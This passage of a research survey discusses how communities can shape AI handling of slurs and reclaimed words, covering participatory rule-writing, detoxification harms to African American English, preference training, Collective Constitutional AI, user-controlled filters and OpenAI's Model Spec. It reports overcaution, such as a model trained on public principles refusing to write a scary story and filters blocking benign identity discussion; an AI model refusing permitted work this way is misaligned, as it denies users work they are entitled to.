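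They tried it on a history tutor for secondary schools, with 11 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and 15 professionals in India. Participants first practised on an unrelated subject, so that the examples would not suggest answers. Then they chatted with the tutor about whatever they liked. The MIT group asked about subjects such as the assassination of Malcolm X, and the Indian group about colonial rule and Kashmir.

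Participants next labelled the tutor's answers in their own words and grouped similar labels. Finally, they met to agree on a set of criteria. Each person presented their top three, and the group discussed them, wrote definitions and ranked the results. Afterwards, each person separately rated how far they agreed with the definitions.

The labels varied widely. The MIT students' labels for one answer about Thanksgiving ranged from "factual" to "racially biased". Both groups often used the word "bias", but the Indian participants mostly meant religious and colonial bias, while the students were more concerned with race and culture. A developer who only counted how often each group used the word would have missed that difference.

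The students ended with six criteria and the Indian group with eleven. Both groups wanted the tutor to show empathy and adjust the difficulty of its answers. The Indian group also wanted it to challenge false premises and avoid telling students how to think. Neither list mentions slurs or misnaming. Soni and colleagues did not train or test a model with the criteria.

The method could still suit a project about slurs. Gay novelists who tried a writing tool might judge it by whether Al and Bob sound like friends rather than by toxicity. A developer's rating scale could easily leave out that criterion.

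### From a conversation about "queer" to a rule

In a hypothetical discussion, the five raters from the movie-night example meet to decide how a chatbot should use the word "queer". The facilitator shows them a biography in which the chatbot calls a gay poet "queer", although he never used the word for himself.

Ed, who is in his sixties, objects to the word "queer" because boys shouted it at him at school. Adam, who is in his twenties, calls himself queer and would be annoyed if a chatbot changed it to "LGBTQ". The facilitator asks Ed whether Adam's preference bothers him, and Ed replies that people can call themselves what they like. Dana adds that a complete ban would stop the chatbot from naming her degree, which is in queer studies.

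If the group had labelled the biography without discussing it, the vote would have been split. The facilitator can use the discussion to draft a rule and read it back to the group.

| Part | Wording | Whose remark it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Do not call a particular person "queer" by default. | Ed |
| Condition | Use the word for someone who uses it for themselves. | Adam |
| Exception | Keep the word in names, titles and quotations. | Dana |

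They then write two test prompts and agree on what a good answer would do:

1. *"Write a one-line biography for each of us. I'm a queer poet from Leeds, and Ed is a gay poet from York."* The answer should keep "queer" for the user and not apply it to Ed.
2. *"What was the 1990 flyer 'Queers Read This' about?"* The answer should give the title in full, without asterisks or a warning.

The first test might reveal a gap in the rule. If the chatbot wrote that both poets belonged to "the queer poetry scene", Ed might say it had broken the rule and Adam might disagree. The group could then add a condition or record that they had not agreed. If the facilitator settled the point alone, the rule would no longer be entirely the group's.

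### Rules too vague to apply

Everyone in that discussion would accept the rule "Be respectful about identity", but it would give a model almost no guidance on the word "queer". Konya and colleagues explain that a vague principle transfers power from the public to the person or model applying it, because they have to decide what it means. Precise wording isn't always enough either. Chance and Chang found that their definitions helped some models and made others worse, and they suggest that communities may need to be involved in ways other than through the prompt.

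One remedy is to let people test a rule while they are still writing it. Feng, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *PolicyPad*, built a shared editor in which a group drafts rules and immediately sees how a model behaves under them. The idea came from watching nine mental health experts draft rules in 19 workshops with OpenAI. In a trial with 22 mental health and legal experts in eight groups, rules written in the editor differed more from existing company policies than rules written in a simpler tool. For example, they gave more specific guidance on when a model should refer someone to a human expert. But the participants had professional experience and advanced training, so the trial does not show how well the editor would work for a community group.

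Another remedy is to start from concrete cases. *PolicyCraft* (2024) presents a website where community members vote on whether particular cases should be allowed, regardless of the current policy, and discuss their reasons. They can then use the cases to write or revise the policy. This would suit slurs well, because people often find it easier to judge a sentence than to define reclamation.

In Konya and colleagues' study of mental health answers, about 600 members of the American public helped write broad objectives and voted on them, and seven experts wrote precise rules for achieving them. Support for each set of objectives was between 96% and 98%. GPT-4o then graded 65 answers against the rules, and its grades correlated strongly with the experts' ratings (0.84, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

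Support was high partly because the researchers kept only objectives that more than 75% of voters backed. An objective that divides people evenly, such as one on whether a model may ever write a reclaimed slur, would not pass. The division of labour also suits slurs less well than medicine. Doctors may know better than the public which advice saves lives, but the people a slur targets are often the best judges of what it does to them, so they should help write the detailed rules as well as the objectives.

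### Facilitators who steer and speakers who dominate

Organisers can influence the result without intending to. Bergman and colleagues chose and edited the conversations and wrote the rules themselves. They acknowledge that their method is not fully participatory and suggest giving participants more control over both steps. As safeguards, they used the two independent sets of notes and showed the outside specialists participants' own words beside the rules. Ungless and colleagues guarded against the same problem by repeatedly checking their merged list against the workshop transcripts.

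Soni and colleagues intervened less but still had some influence. At first, participants used labels such as "summary" and "introduction", so the researchers changed the participants' training until the labels were about values. This made the labels more useful but also taught participants which answers the researchers wanted. CALMA has the better safeguard at the end, because participants defined the criteria themselves and could register disagreement in private. Any project could copy this by asking participants to approve or reject the final wording of each rule.

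Some participants can also talk over others or make them reluctant to disagree. Ungless and colleagues kept their workshops small and made sure that no person of colour was the only one in a group. Bergman and colleagues had a professional moderator manage turn-taking and collected anonymous ratings before and after each discussion. These ratings can show that people changed their answers, but not whether an argument persuaded them or they gave in.

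Soni and colleagues had each person present their own choices before the open discussion. Even so, men were overrepresented in both groups, and the 12 people in the Indian group's online discussion had too little time. Some of them also said their own inflexibility made consensus hard to reach. The researchers suggest that future projects hold smaller sessions for people whom others might drown out, with advocates present to help.

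### A few people taken to speak for millions

Nine Latino participants cannot represent everyone in the United States whom the term "illegal aliens" might hurt. Bergman and colleagues do not claim that their rules are complete, and they recommend repeating the process with other groups. Soni and colleagues warn against treating their criteria as any community's preferences, because they did not choose participants to be representative.

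Combining workshops with a survey helps, as T3 shows. Twenty people in a workshop can explain why a refusal is insulting, and a survey of a hundred can show that opinion on a total ban is divided. But a larger sample doesn't remove the disagreements that Chance and colleagues found within communities. A nationally representative sample, such as the American one described in CIP's *Community Models*, would also include few members of any small group.

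Developers could skip discussion and infer a community's norms from what it already accepts online. *Density-Guided Response Optimization* (2026) describes such a method but acknowledges that the results reflect active members, moderators and the platform. People who left because of slurs would have no influence, and the method would not record why anyone accepted a post.

Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, doubt that better sampling can solve the problem. They argue that a "participatory ceiling" limits how much any community can shape a model meant for almost every purpose. People who help write its rules usually have no say over its training data or where companies use it, and no guarantee that their rules will change anything. They also have to discuss abstract questions, and a teacher can say more about a tutoring tool in her own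 classroom than about whether AI in general should be "respectful".

Suresh and colleagues therefore propose that most participation happen closer to where a model is used. Organisations in one field would develop shared data, rules and tests, and the people affected by a particular product would adapt them or reject the product. For slurs in fiction, LGBTQ writers' groups could maintain a common set of rules and test prompts, and a publisher could work with its own authors to adjust them for its writing tool. The few dozen people advising would then know the tool and be able to describe its readers. They would still have to work within the hard rules of the company behind the underlying model.

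## Training a text-generating model on community judgements

Communities use labels and rules to indicate which finished texts are acceptable. Training a text-generating model on these judgements changes the probability it assigns to each possible next piece of text.

A developer can use the label "derogatory" to make a model less likely to write a sentence, but the label doesn't specify what the model should write instead. A model could satisfy every label about the f-word by never writing it, or by changing the subject whenever gay characters appear. An audit of a classifier would reveal mistakes on friendly uses of the word, but auditors would find no friendly uses to check in the output of a model that avoids it.

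### Filtering or tagging the training text

Developers can apply community judgements as early as the choice of training text, by training a classifier on community members' labels and removing the text it rejects. The classifier has to work on billions of pages, and existing classifiers treat dialects unequally. *Data Caricatures* tested 16 automated filters for language, quality and toxicity, and found that 13 were more likely to remove African American English than the English associated with white Americans.

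Keeping every text also has drawbacks. Three native speakers of African American English read texts in the dialect that had passed C4's blocklist. They judged 28.9% inappropriate for a model to generate and 24.5% likely to reinforce stereotypes. But they agreed little on which texts were inappropriate (kappa 0.188) and no more than chance on which reinforced stereotypes (−0.021), so filters based on different speakers' labels would remove different texts.

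Tagging keeps the text but puts a label in front of it, such as "friendly use between members" or "abuse". When the model generates text, the developer asks for text with the friendly label. The model still learns what abuse looks like, which it needs to quote or explain it. However, tagging depends on how accurately the text is labelled. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, expect models guided by labels to show the same biases as filtered ones.

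### Rejecting drafts

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and use a classifier to choose among the model's drafts. This needs only a few thousand labelled texts, and a classifier such as LlamaCitizen could do it. The community could later correct the classifier without the larger model being retrained.

Xu and colleagues tested this with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. GPT-2 wrote ten continuations of each prompt, and a program returned the one with the lowest toxicity score. The method helped little with toxic prompts because GPT-2 rarely wrote non-toxic continuations of them. If 5% of continuations were acceptable, a set of ten would include at least one acceptable continuation only 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

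Returning the draft with the lowest score is also a poor rule for reclaimed slurs. Suppose a model writes ten drafts of the novelist's scene. In nine, Al uses the f-word affectionately, and the classifier scores each draft 0.20. In the tenth, he says "mate" instead, and the score is 0.05. The program would return the tenth draft even if gay readers accepted all ten. Returning the first draft that scores below an agreed cut-off would avoid this.

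### Training on pairs of answers

Preference training uses people's choices between two answers to the same request. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, describe two common methods. One first trains a reward model, which learns to predict people's choices, and then trains the writing model to earn high scores from it. The other, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), skips the reward model and uses the pairs directly. Its loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is:

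loss = −log σ( β × [ log( π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x) ) − log( π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x) ) ] )

Here x is the request, y₁ is the preferred answer and y₂ is the rejected one. π is the probability that the model now gives an answer, and π₀ is that probability before this training. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

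Before training, both logarithms are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the bracket becomes log 2 − log 0.5 = 1.39. With β at 0.1, a common setting, the loss drops to 0.63.

Most of the community data described so far consists of labels on single posts, so a developer would have to collect judgements on pairs of answers separately. In the best pairs, the two answers differ in only one respect. If they differ in length, plot and choice of slur, nobody can tell which difference the raters were responding to. Comparing a scene in which Al is affectionate with one in which Al is contemptuous teaches the model about tone, and comparing the finished scene with a refusal teaches the model to attempt the scene.

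### Detoxification and African American English

Xu and colleagues gave an early warning that such training can harm the people it should protect. They detoxified GPT-2 in four ways: choosing among its drafts, fine-tuning it on non-toxic comments, and using either a classifier (PPLM) or a second language model (GeDi) to adjust its word choices as it wrote. All four methods depended on online comments that crowd workers had labelled. The researchers left out comments that between 10% and 50% of raters had called toxic, which removed much of the disagreement among raters.

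All four methods made the output less toxic. The researchers checked for side effects by measuring perplexity, which indicates how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain about each next piece of text as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely options. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on non-toxic tweets in White-aligned English, and by 4.3 on non-toxic tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim". GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on White-aligned English before detoxification, and almost 400 times as high after strong detoxification with GeDi.

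Detoxification also made the models' writing worse. Crowd workers compared continuations of 100 half-finished tweets, 50 in African American English and 50 in White-aligned English, and the detoxified models strayed from the topic more often on the African American English tweets. One of these, about confronting a man, used a form of the n-word where the White-aligned version had "guy". A detoxified model continued it with "in heaven and he was like, 'Oh you're from Michigan'".

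Xu and colleagues attribute the damage to the labels. Crowd workers often mistake the dialect for abuse, and much real abuse mentions minority groups, so the labels linked both the dialect and identity words to toxicity. The model tested, GPT-2, is very old, and the workers who rated its writing may not have known the dialect well either. But the cause Xu and colleagues identify would apply to any model trained on similar labels.

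Later studies confirm that models handle African American English worse, though they do not show how much safety training contributes. Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models on requests and answers that software had converted into the dialect. All became less accurate, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. One scored an answer that gave away a partner's phone PIN below the alternative when the request was in standard English, but above it when the request was in dialect. When requests were in dialect, all 17 also scored answers in standard English higher than answers in dialect. This pattern was much less consistent when the researchers compared texts written by people, without requests.

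Two studies compare models with and without safety training. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) reports that this training reduces usefulness more for non-English users than for English users, but it did not test dialects. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025), by contrast, suggests that safeguards had been limiting a difference in treatment. It used questions in African American English to compare Llama 3.1 8B with a version that had no safeguards. Accuracy hardly changed, but the version without safeguards simplified its explanations even more.

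Both effects are possible, because safety training may reduce some biases but not others. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) suggests that this training suppresses a model's reactions to explicit mentions of race but leaves its reactions to dialect intact. A developer who trains on slur labels should therefore test the model on harmless text in the affected dialects, including text without slurs, before and after training.

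### A repair that changes the model as it writes

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) examines six open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. Even after text in African American English, standard English continuations had a lower perplexity in all six, meaning they were more predictable to the model. The researchers then tried activation steering, which alters the numbers a model computes internally while it writes. They ran 7,000 tweets through each model in both dialects, averaged the difference in those numbers, and added that average at four of the model's layers.

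Steering made the models choose the continuation in the matching dialect 18 to 24 percentage points more often, while fine-tuning raised the rate by only 6 to 12 points. Three native speakers on the research team then compared steered and ordinary continuations of 200 texts without knowing which was which. They judged the steered continuation the better match in 73% of cases and the ordinary one in 10%, and found the steered text exaggerated less often. A developer could try the same method with matched pairs of affectionate and contemptuous uses of a slur.

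### Training on principles from the public

Constitutional AI replaces most human comparisons with written principles. A language model reads two answers and chooses the one that better fits a principle, and these choices become the preferences used for training. People have to supply only the principles and a set of requests.

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, used this method to train a model on principles from the American public.

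1. *Collecting statements.* They recruited 1,002 adults who had already heard of generative AI. Participants voted on short statements about how a chatbot should behave and could then add their own. They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements, and 275 statements remained after the researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable entries.
2. *Selecting them.* Software sorted participants into two groups by how they had voted. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the shares of the two groups that agreed with it. If 90% of one group and 85% of the other agreed, the score was 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.77. They kept statements above about 0.72, which gave them 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution.
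3. *Rewriting them.* They merged similar statements and turned them into 75 instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".
4. *Training.* They trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same.

The two models did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics. The public's model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of BBQ, a test that asks questions without giving enough information to answer them and checks whether the model relies on a stereotype. The difference was comparatively large for disability, which the public's principles mention. The public's model also more often declined to give opinions. Declining is the right response to BBQ's ambiguous questions, so greater caution may explain part of the improvement.

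That caution could be a problem for writers of fiction. One of the public's principles was "Choose the response that is least scary". When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the model trained on the public's principles refused, while the one trained on Anthropic's principles wrote the story.

The public's principles oppose racist and sexist remarks and hate speech, but none mentions slurs, quotation or reclaimed words. Given two versions of the novelist's scene and the principle "Choose the response that is least toxic", a model would probably pick the version without the f-word.

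Huang and colleagues consulted the general public rather than the groups that slurs target. They matched the sample to the adult population by age, gender, income and region, but the survey company could not record race. The final principles do not include one of the researchers' own starting statements, that AI should put the needs of marginalised communities first.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a form of majority rule. Multiplying the two groups' scores gives a minority some protection, but only if the minority is large enough to form its own group. If a voting group of 600 included ten transgender people and they all objected, they would lower the group's agreement by less than 2 percentage points. A developer could avoid this by replacing the public's statements with rules from a community project such as STELA or CALMA.

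Such rules should stay specific. *C3AI* (2025) cites earlier research in which a few general principles produced a fairly harmless model but specific ones gave finer control. The rule about "queer" from the five raters' discussion could become "Choose the response that calls a person 'queer' only if that person uses the word". The original version of Constitutional AI draws a principle at random for each comparison, so in a list of 75, this rule would come up about 1.3% of the time, usually for answers unrelated to the word. It would have more effect if the developer paired it with requests about people's identities.

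Nobody measured how well the public's model followed each of its principles, which Huang and colleagues list as future work. The project also had little influence on Anthropic's products. Peter and Devlin (2025) report in *Decentralising LLM Alignment* that the company adopted only one of the publicly voted principles in its later models.

### Learning from replies a community already accepts

*Density-Guided Response Optimization* presents a way to produce preference pairs without asking anyone to label or vote. It assumes that a community will accept replies similar to those it already keeps, answers and upvotes.

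A program first converts each past reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. When a new post arrives, it finds the 150 most similar earlier posts and looks at the replies they received. It then calculates how densely those replies cluster around a candidate reply:

density = average of exp( −distance² / 2σ² ) over the 150 replies

In this formula, σ is a distance that sets how quickly a neighbour's influence fades. Suppose there were only three past replies and σ was 1. A candidate at distances of 0.5, 1 and 1 from them would have a density of 0.70, and one at distances of 2, 2 and 3 a density of 0.09. The program would record the first as preferred and the second as rejected, then pass the pair to DPO.

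The researchers tested the idea on seven Reddit forums where users' votes showed which of two replies they preferred. The preferred reply had the higher density in 57% to 72% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A reward model trained on human preferences picked the preferred reply in 65% to 80% of cases. Accuracy fell in every forum when the researchers ignored the topic and compared candidates with replies from the whole forum. The method needed little data, reaching 95% of its best accuracy with 50 to 1,450 pairs.

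The past replies used in this check included the less popular ones, so the result shows that people tend to prefer typical replies, not that density detects approval. Accuracy was also higher where users agreed more strongly, so it may be lower for slurs, which even members of the same community often disagree about.

The researchers then trained a small model, Pythia-2.8B, for communities with no preference labels. These were eating disorder support groups on Reddit, Twitter and specialist forums, and groups on the Russian-language network VK that documented a conflict. Three language models judged which replies were more relevant and sounded more authentic. The table shows how often they preferred the density-trained model.

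| Community | Against the unadapted model | Against a model given examples in its prompt | Against a model fine-tuned on the community's posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating disorders, Reddit | 75.4% | 65.8% | 53.8% |
| Eating disorders, forums | 72.2% | 64.1% | 57.6% |
| Eating disorders, Twitter | 76.1% | 66.3% | 56.9% |
| Conflict documentation, VK | 80.7% | 59.9% | 55.3% |

The last column is the fairest test of density, and the advantage there is small. For the Reddit group it is also uncertain, because the paper's text gives 58.8% but its table gives 53.8%. On a sample of 200 replies, the language models' verdicts matched the majority of three human experts 78% of the time. But a reply could win by sounding like the forum even if it was bad for the reader, which matters a great deal in a group about eating disorders.

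Density is a poor guide for ranking candidates when none of them resembles anything the community has accepted. In one case, members were discussing whether pharmacy-made versions of a weight-loss drug were safe. The program ranked a sentence about low-carbohydrate diets above a reply that at least mentioned the drug.

A greater danger is that the method copies exclusionary norms. In a forum where most gay members joke with the t-word, replies containing it would lie in a dense region, and the program would rate them highly regardless of what the few transgender members thought. In an openly racist forum, the same steps would train a model to use slurs derogatorily. Organised users could also flood a forum with posts or votes to shift what counts as normal. The researchers acknowledge that their method reproduces harmful norms, and they advise against using it across a whole platform or deploying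 it without the community's consent and a way for members to complain.

A further problem is that embeddings may place an affectionate sentence close to a contemptuous one if both contain the same slur, because embeddings capture topic and wording well. Before training, a developer could ask community members to read the highest-density replies that contain slurs and remove any they reject.

### One request from two communities

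Suppose a student society and a support group for older gay men use the same chatbot. Each asks it to "write a one-line welcome for new members", and the model produces two drafts:

- Draft A: "Welcome to our queer family!"
- Draft B: "Welcome to our LGBT family!"

The students prefer A because B sounds like an official form. The older men prefer B because many of them had "queer" shouted at them when they were young. The table shows what each group would contribute and what would happen if the developer merged their contributions.

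| Method | Students | Older men | Merged result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting drafts | Both are acceptable | A is unacceptable | Depends on who supplied more labels |
| Preference pairs | A over B | B over A | The group with more pairs prevails |
| Written principles | "Choose the response that uses 'queer' for the group" | "Choose the response that avoids 'queer'" | Changes with the principle drawn |
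| Density | Past posts resemble A | Past posts resemble B | Favours whoever posted more on the subject |

Merging preference pairs can nearly erase the smaller group's choice. Suppose 60% of the pairs favour A. The DPO loss is lowest when σ(β × bracket) equals 0.60, which makes the bracket log(0.6 / 0.4) / 0.1 ≈ 4.05. The probability of A relative to B then rises by a factor of e^4.05, or about 57. A model that had written the two drafts equally often would now write A about 98% of the time. Real training moves in this direction but may stop before reaching this point. Peter and Devlin describe the general effect as a collapse of the model's output onto the preferences of the group used for training.

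One way a developer can keep the two norms apart is to train a separate copy of the model, or a small add-on to it, for each community. This prevents the students' pairs from affecting the older men's model. However, each group needs enough data of its own, and a person who belongs to both has to pick one.

Another option is to put the community's name in every training request. The request x in the DPO formula then differs for each group, so their preference pairs no longer contradict each other. The model can still learn preferences the groups share, such as a dislike of stiff, formal greetings.

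The developer could instead supply each community's rules or examples in the prompt. These are the easiest to update, but the prompted model in the table of win rates lost to density training in every community. Rules can also affect uses they weren't meant to cover. When Chance and Chang added a statement protecting reclaimed slurs to one moderation model's policy, the model also flagged fewer derogatory uses.

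### How a model knows which norm applies

Separate norms help only if the model receives the right community label. The safest source is an explicit setting, such as one the student society chooses for its chatbot. Guessing the community from someone's writing is riskier because many people write in a dialect without sharing the norms or identity a developer might associate with it.

In *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) asked 104 Black Americans when a model should write African American English. Participants could choose always, never, automatic detection, a switch controlled by the user, or no preference. Across seven situations, most answers favoured either mainstream English or a switch. Participants leaned towards mainstream English in formal settings such as email and were more open to automatic detection in text messages.

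Poor imitation does not explain this reluctance. In a separate part of the study, 228 Black Americans judged continuations by three models that were given a few examples of the dialect. They found the text as authentic as transcripts of real speech, and neither mocking nor offensive. A model may be able to write convincingly in a community's style when members would rather it didn't, and the same could be true of reclaimed slurs.

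The user's community is not always the relevant one. In the novelist's scene, Al and Bob's friendship determines how they use the f-word, whoever the novelist is. Peter and Devlin make a similar point by contrasting a chatbot that advises voters with one that plays a video game character, which might need to use a word that the adviser should never write.

When nothing indicates which norm applies, the model should default to the draft that does less harm if it guesses wrong, even if another draft is more popular. The students find draft B dull, but draft A reminds some of the older men of being bullied, so draft B is the better default. The students can still ask the model to use "queer".

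### Which methods researchers have tested on slurs

Most evidence for these methods comes from general preferences, toxicity or dialect.

| Method | Closest test on slurs | What researchers have mainly tested |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering training text | Counts of the pages that blocklists remove | Losses by dialect and topic |
| Rejecting drafts | Classifiers judging posts that contain slurs | Toxicity and dialect |
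| Preference pairs | None | General helpfulness, toxicity and dialect |
| Written principles | None | Stereotypes, helpfulness and harmlessness |
| Density | None | Replies in support and conflict groups |
| Activation steering | None | Dialect |

There appears to be no published study in which researchers trained a text-generating model on a community's judgements about slurs and then asked members to read its output. A developer could run a small first test by turning the IYKYK posts into writing requests and having ingroup raters compare pairs of answers. After the developer trained the model on the comparisons for half of the requests, the same raters could read its answers to the other half, along with some slur-free text in African American English to check for the damage that Xu and colleagues found.

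## Letting users set their own tolerance

A model trained on a community's judgements gives every member the same default, including those who were outvoted. A developer can instead let each user make part of the decision. *Recourse* is a person's ability to change a program's decision that affects them. Researchers first studied it in areas such as lending and hiring, where rejected applicants need to know what to change to get a different decision.

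Chien, McKee and colleagues (2024), in *Recourse for Reclamation*, adapted the idea to chatbots by letting users change the filter on their replies. They argue that a fixed toxicity filter can't adjust when a word's meaning changes. If raters treated "queer" as an insult when they labelled the training data, the filter will keep treating it as one, however many people have since reclaimed it.

### Two thresholds and two questions

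An ordinary filter has a single threshold. Chien and colleagues use two (0.35 and 0.7) because a company may be strict about text that could bring legal trouble but flexible about text that merely conflicts with some people's norms.

1. The chatbot drafts a reply. The program drops very common words and splits the rest into overlapping phrases of two or three words.
2. Perspective scores each phrase, and the highest score counts as the score for the reply.
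3. If the score is below 0.35, the user sees the reply.
4. If it is 0.7 or higher, the user sees only a fixed message that ends "I don't know".
5. If it falls in between, the program shows a preview. This names the two most toxic phrases and the categories they probably belong to, such as "insult", and asks whether the user wants to see the reply. If the user declines, the program blocks the phrase for the rest of the session.
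6. If the user opens the reply, the program asks whether to filter similar ones in future. The user can approve the phrase, block it for the session or decide later. The program stops scoring approved phrases, so they no longer trigger a question.

Suppose a chatbot drafts three replies whose highest-scoring phrases get 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8.

| Score | What the user sees | What the program remembers |
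|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | The reply | Nothing |
| 0.5 | A preview, then the reply if the user asks for it | The phrase, as approved or blocked, unless the user puts off the decision |
| 0.8 | "I don't know" | Nothing |

The paper's description of the last question differs from its pseudocode, in which two of the three possible answers approve the phrase and none blocks it. The description is the better guide for anyone rebuilding the program, since a user who has just read something unpleasant needs a way to refuse it.

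The 0.8 row is a serious problem for reclaimed slurs. Kurrek and colleagues mention a friendly greeting with the n-word that scored above 0.9, so this program would hide it without offering the user a choice. The upper threshold also measures legal risk poorly, since a politely worded libel could score 0.1 and pass.

Like a blocklist, the memory for phrases matches wording and ignores context. After a user approves "queer family", the program could still ask about "queer friends". The approval would also apply if "queer family" later appeared in a hostile sentence, and the program would stop that sentence only if another phrase in it scored high enough.

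### The pilot with 30 volunteers

Chien and colleagues recruited 30 volunteers through internal chat channels at Google DeepMind and excluded three who failed an attention check, leaving 27. Each person talked about "identity" for up to ten minutes with Chinchilla, an older DeepMind model, once with recourse and once with a fixed filter at 0.35. The order was random, and the instructions did not explain the difference between the two conditions.

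| Measure | Fixed filter | With recourse |
|---|---|---|
| Times the filter fired per conversation, average | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Times the filter fired per conversation, median | 3 | 2 |
| Usability, from 0 to 100 | 58.9 | 66.8 |

Filtering dropped largely because of the design. Participants chose to see the reply every time they got a preview, so a score between the thresholds no longer automatically produced "I don't know". The medians differ less than the averages, which suggests that a few heavily filtered conversations raised the average for the fixed version.

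The usability gain of 7.9 points has a 95% confidence interval of 2.6 to 13.8, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But it may not come from having a choice. A fixed filter at 0.7 would have shown the same replies without asking participants to set anything, and they might have liked that just as much. The pilot did not include a fixed filter for comparison.

Participants' answers about future filtering are hard to interpret. Chien and colleagues report the question as "should we filter responses like this in the future?" Participants answered "yes" 68.3% of the time and "no" 14.5%, and put off the decision 17.1%. The researchers take "yes" to mean that people wanted to adjust the filter, but read literally, it would mean that they wanted more filtering.

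Participants also felt less able to change the chatbot's answers when they had recourse. On a five-point scale, agreement that the chatbot "allows me to modify its responses" was 0.81 points lower than with the fixed filter. Chien and colleagues suggest that the questions raised expectations that the program failed to meet. Users could decide whether to see a reply but could not change its content.

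The conversations also show that a filter can limit discussion. One participant got so many "I don't know" replies about race and LGBT rights that they mostly talked about class instead. The scoring flagged a list of feminist books, a statement about bisexual people's mental health and a reply that quoted insults because the user had asked for examples.

These results do not show that recourse helps people who reclaim slurs. The researchers did not test reclaimed slurs specifically, and they asked no demographic questions, so they could not compare groups. They also acknowledge that volunteers from a technology company give little insight into the views of marginalised communities.

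### What a present-day version would need

Google closes Perspective at the end of December 2026, so a new version would need another classifier. That classifier would have to return a score, because a "safe" or "unsafe" flag leaves no middle range for the user to control. The developer would also have to choose new thresholds. Chien and colleagues picked 0.35 and 0.7 so that participants would see the questions often, and the same numbers could mean something different on another classifier's scale.

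A sensible way to choose the upper threshold would be to run the classifier on posts that ingroup raters have already labelled. If most of the reclaimed uses they accept score below the threshold and most abuse scores above it, users can safely set their own tolerance within the lower range. If the scores overlap too much for a threshold to separate the two, the developer needs a better classifier.

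Current language models could also replace the memory for phrases by checking each new reply against a description of what the user has approved. A novelist, for example, might approve "slurs in dialogue between friends in this book". This approach would record the reason for the approval as well as the words, but it would need testing because models often misjudge reclaimed uses of slurs.

The preview needs to change too. It shows users the most offensive phrases before they can choose whether to see them, which defeats the purpose for someone who finds a slur painful to read. It could instead read "this reply contains an anti-gay slur in dialogue" and offer the full text, a masked version or a rewrite. The rewrite option would also give users some of the control that participants in the pilot felt they lacked.

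Even an improved filter can only release text that the model has written. If the model learned in training to avoid the f-word, the novelist will get a refusal or a scene without the word, so he will have nothing to approve.

### What chatbot developers let people change

OpenAI's published rules for its models, the Model Spec, also let users change some limits but not others. The February 2025 version makes avoiding profanity a "guideline", the weakest kind of rule (OpenAI, 2025). Context alone can override a guideline. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate does not also have to ask it to swear.

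The hard rule against hateful content covered slurs, and users and deploying companies could not lift it. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI also committed to never letting customisation or personalisation of its own products, such as ChatGPT, override anything above the level of a guideline, except where local law required it. OpenAI could therefore give ChatGPT a more casual personality that swore more, but not one that was more willing to use slurs.

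OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, organises the company's guidance around five values, including harm minimisation and faithfulness to human intent. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI dropped most of its style rules and kept most other rules as defaults that users and developers can change. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), OpenAI explains in its list of changes that style should depend more on users' preferences.

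OpenAI may have removed the guideline on swearing along with the other style rules, but swearing probably remains a matter of preference either way. The hard rule on slurs is probably still in place. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old and judged them similar in practice, with the order of authority basically unchanged. Users still have to say explicitly that they want to override some defaults, while context alone can override guidelines.

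Companies that deploy a model still rank above its users, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), so if a school's homework helper doesn't allow profanity, a pupil cannot change that.

The new version also covers how a model should use past conversations and stored memories. Mowshowitz summarises the advice as adjusting to a user's history without overgeneralising, overriding the details of a request or revealing private information. With stored memories, the novelist might not have to explain in every session that Al and Bob are gay friends. But a model might also conclude from the same conversations that the novelist is gay, and reveal this to someone who shares his account.

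Another addition is a default of following relevant social norms. For slurs, it is hard to decide which norms are relevant, because gay friends, a classroom and a publisher's readers may have different ones.

Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for Claude, and *SpecEval* mentions traits such as "open-mindedness" that Anthropic tries to train into its models. A model that relies on judgement may better handle a case that no rule anticipates, such as Al's remark. However, a detailed rule gives a writer or a community group something specific to check and object to. In both cases, they would have to test the model to find out what it writes.

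### Why ChatGPT began to swear more

In August 2026, many users noticed ChatGPT swearing more. TechRadar's *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs* describes a chat about an anime series in which the chatbot used a form of "fuck". The writer, Graham Barlow, had used phrases like "God damn", but the chatbot introduced the stronger word. Jordan News' *ChatGPT uses profanity more frequently as users notice sudden shift* mentions a recipe with an expletive in its measurement of sliced green onions.

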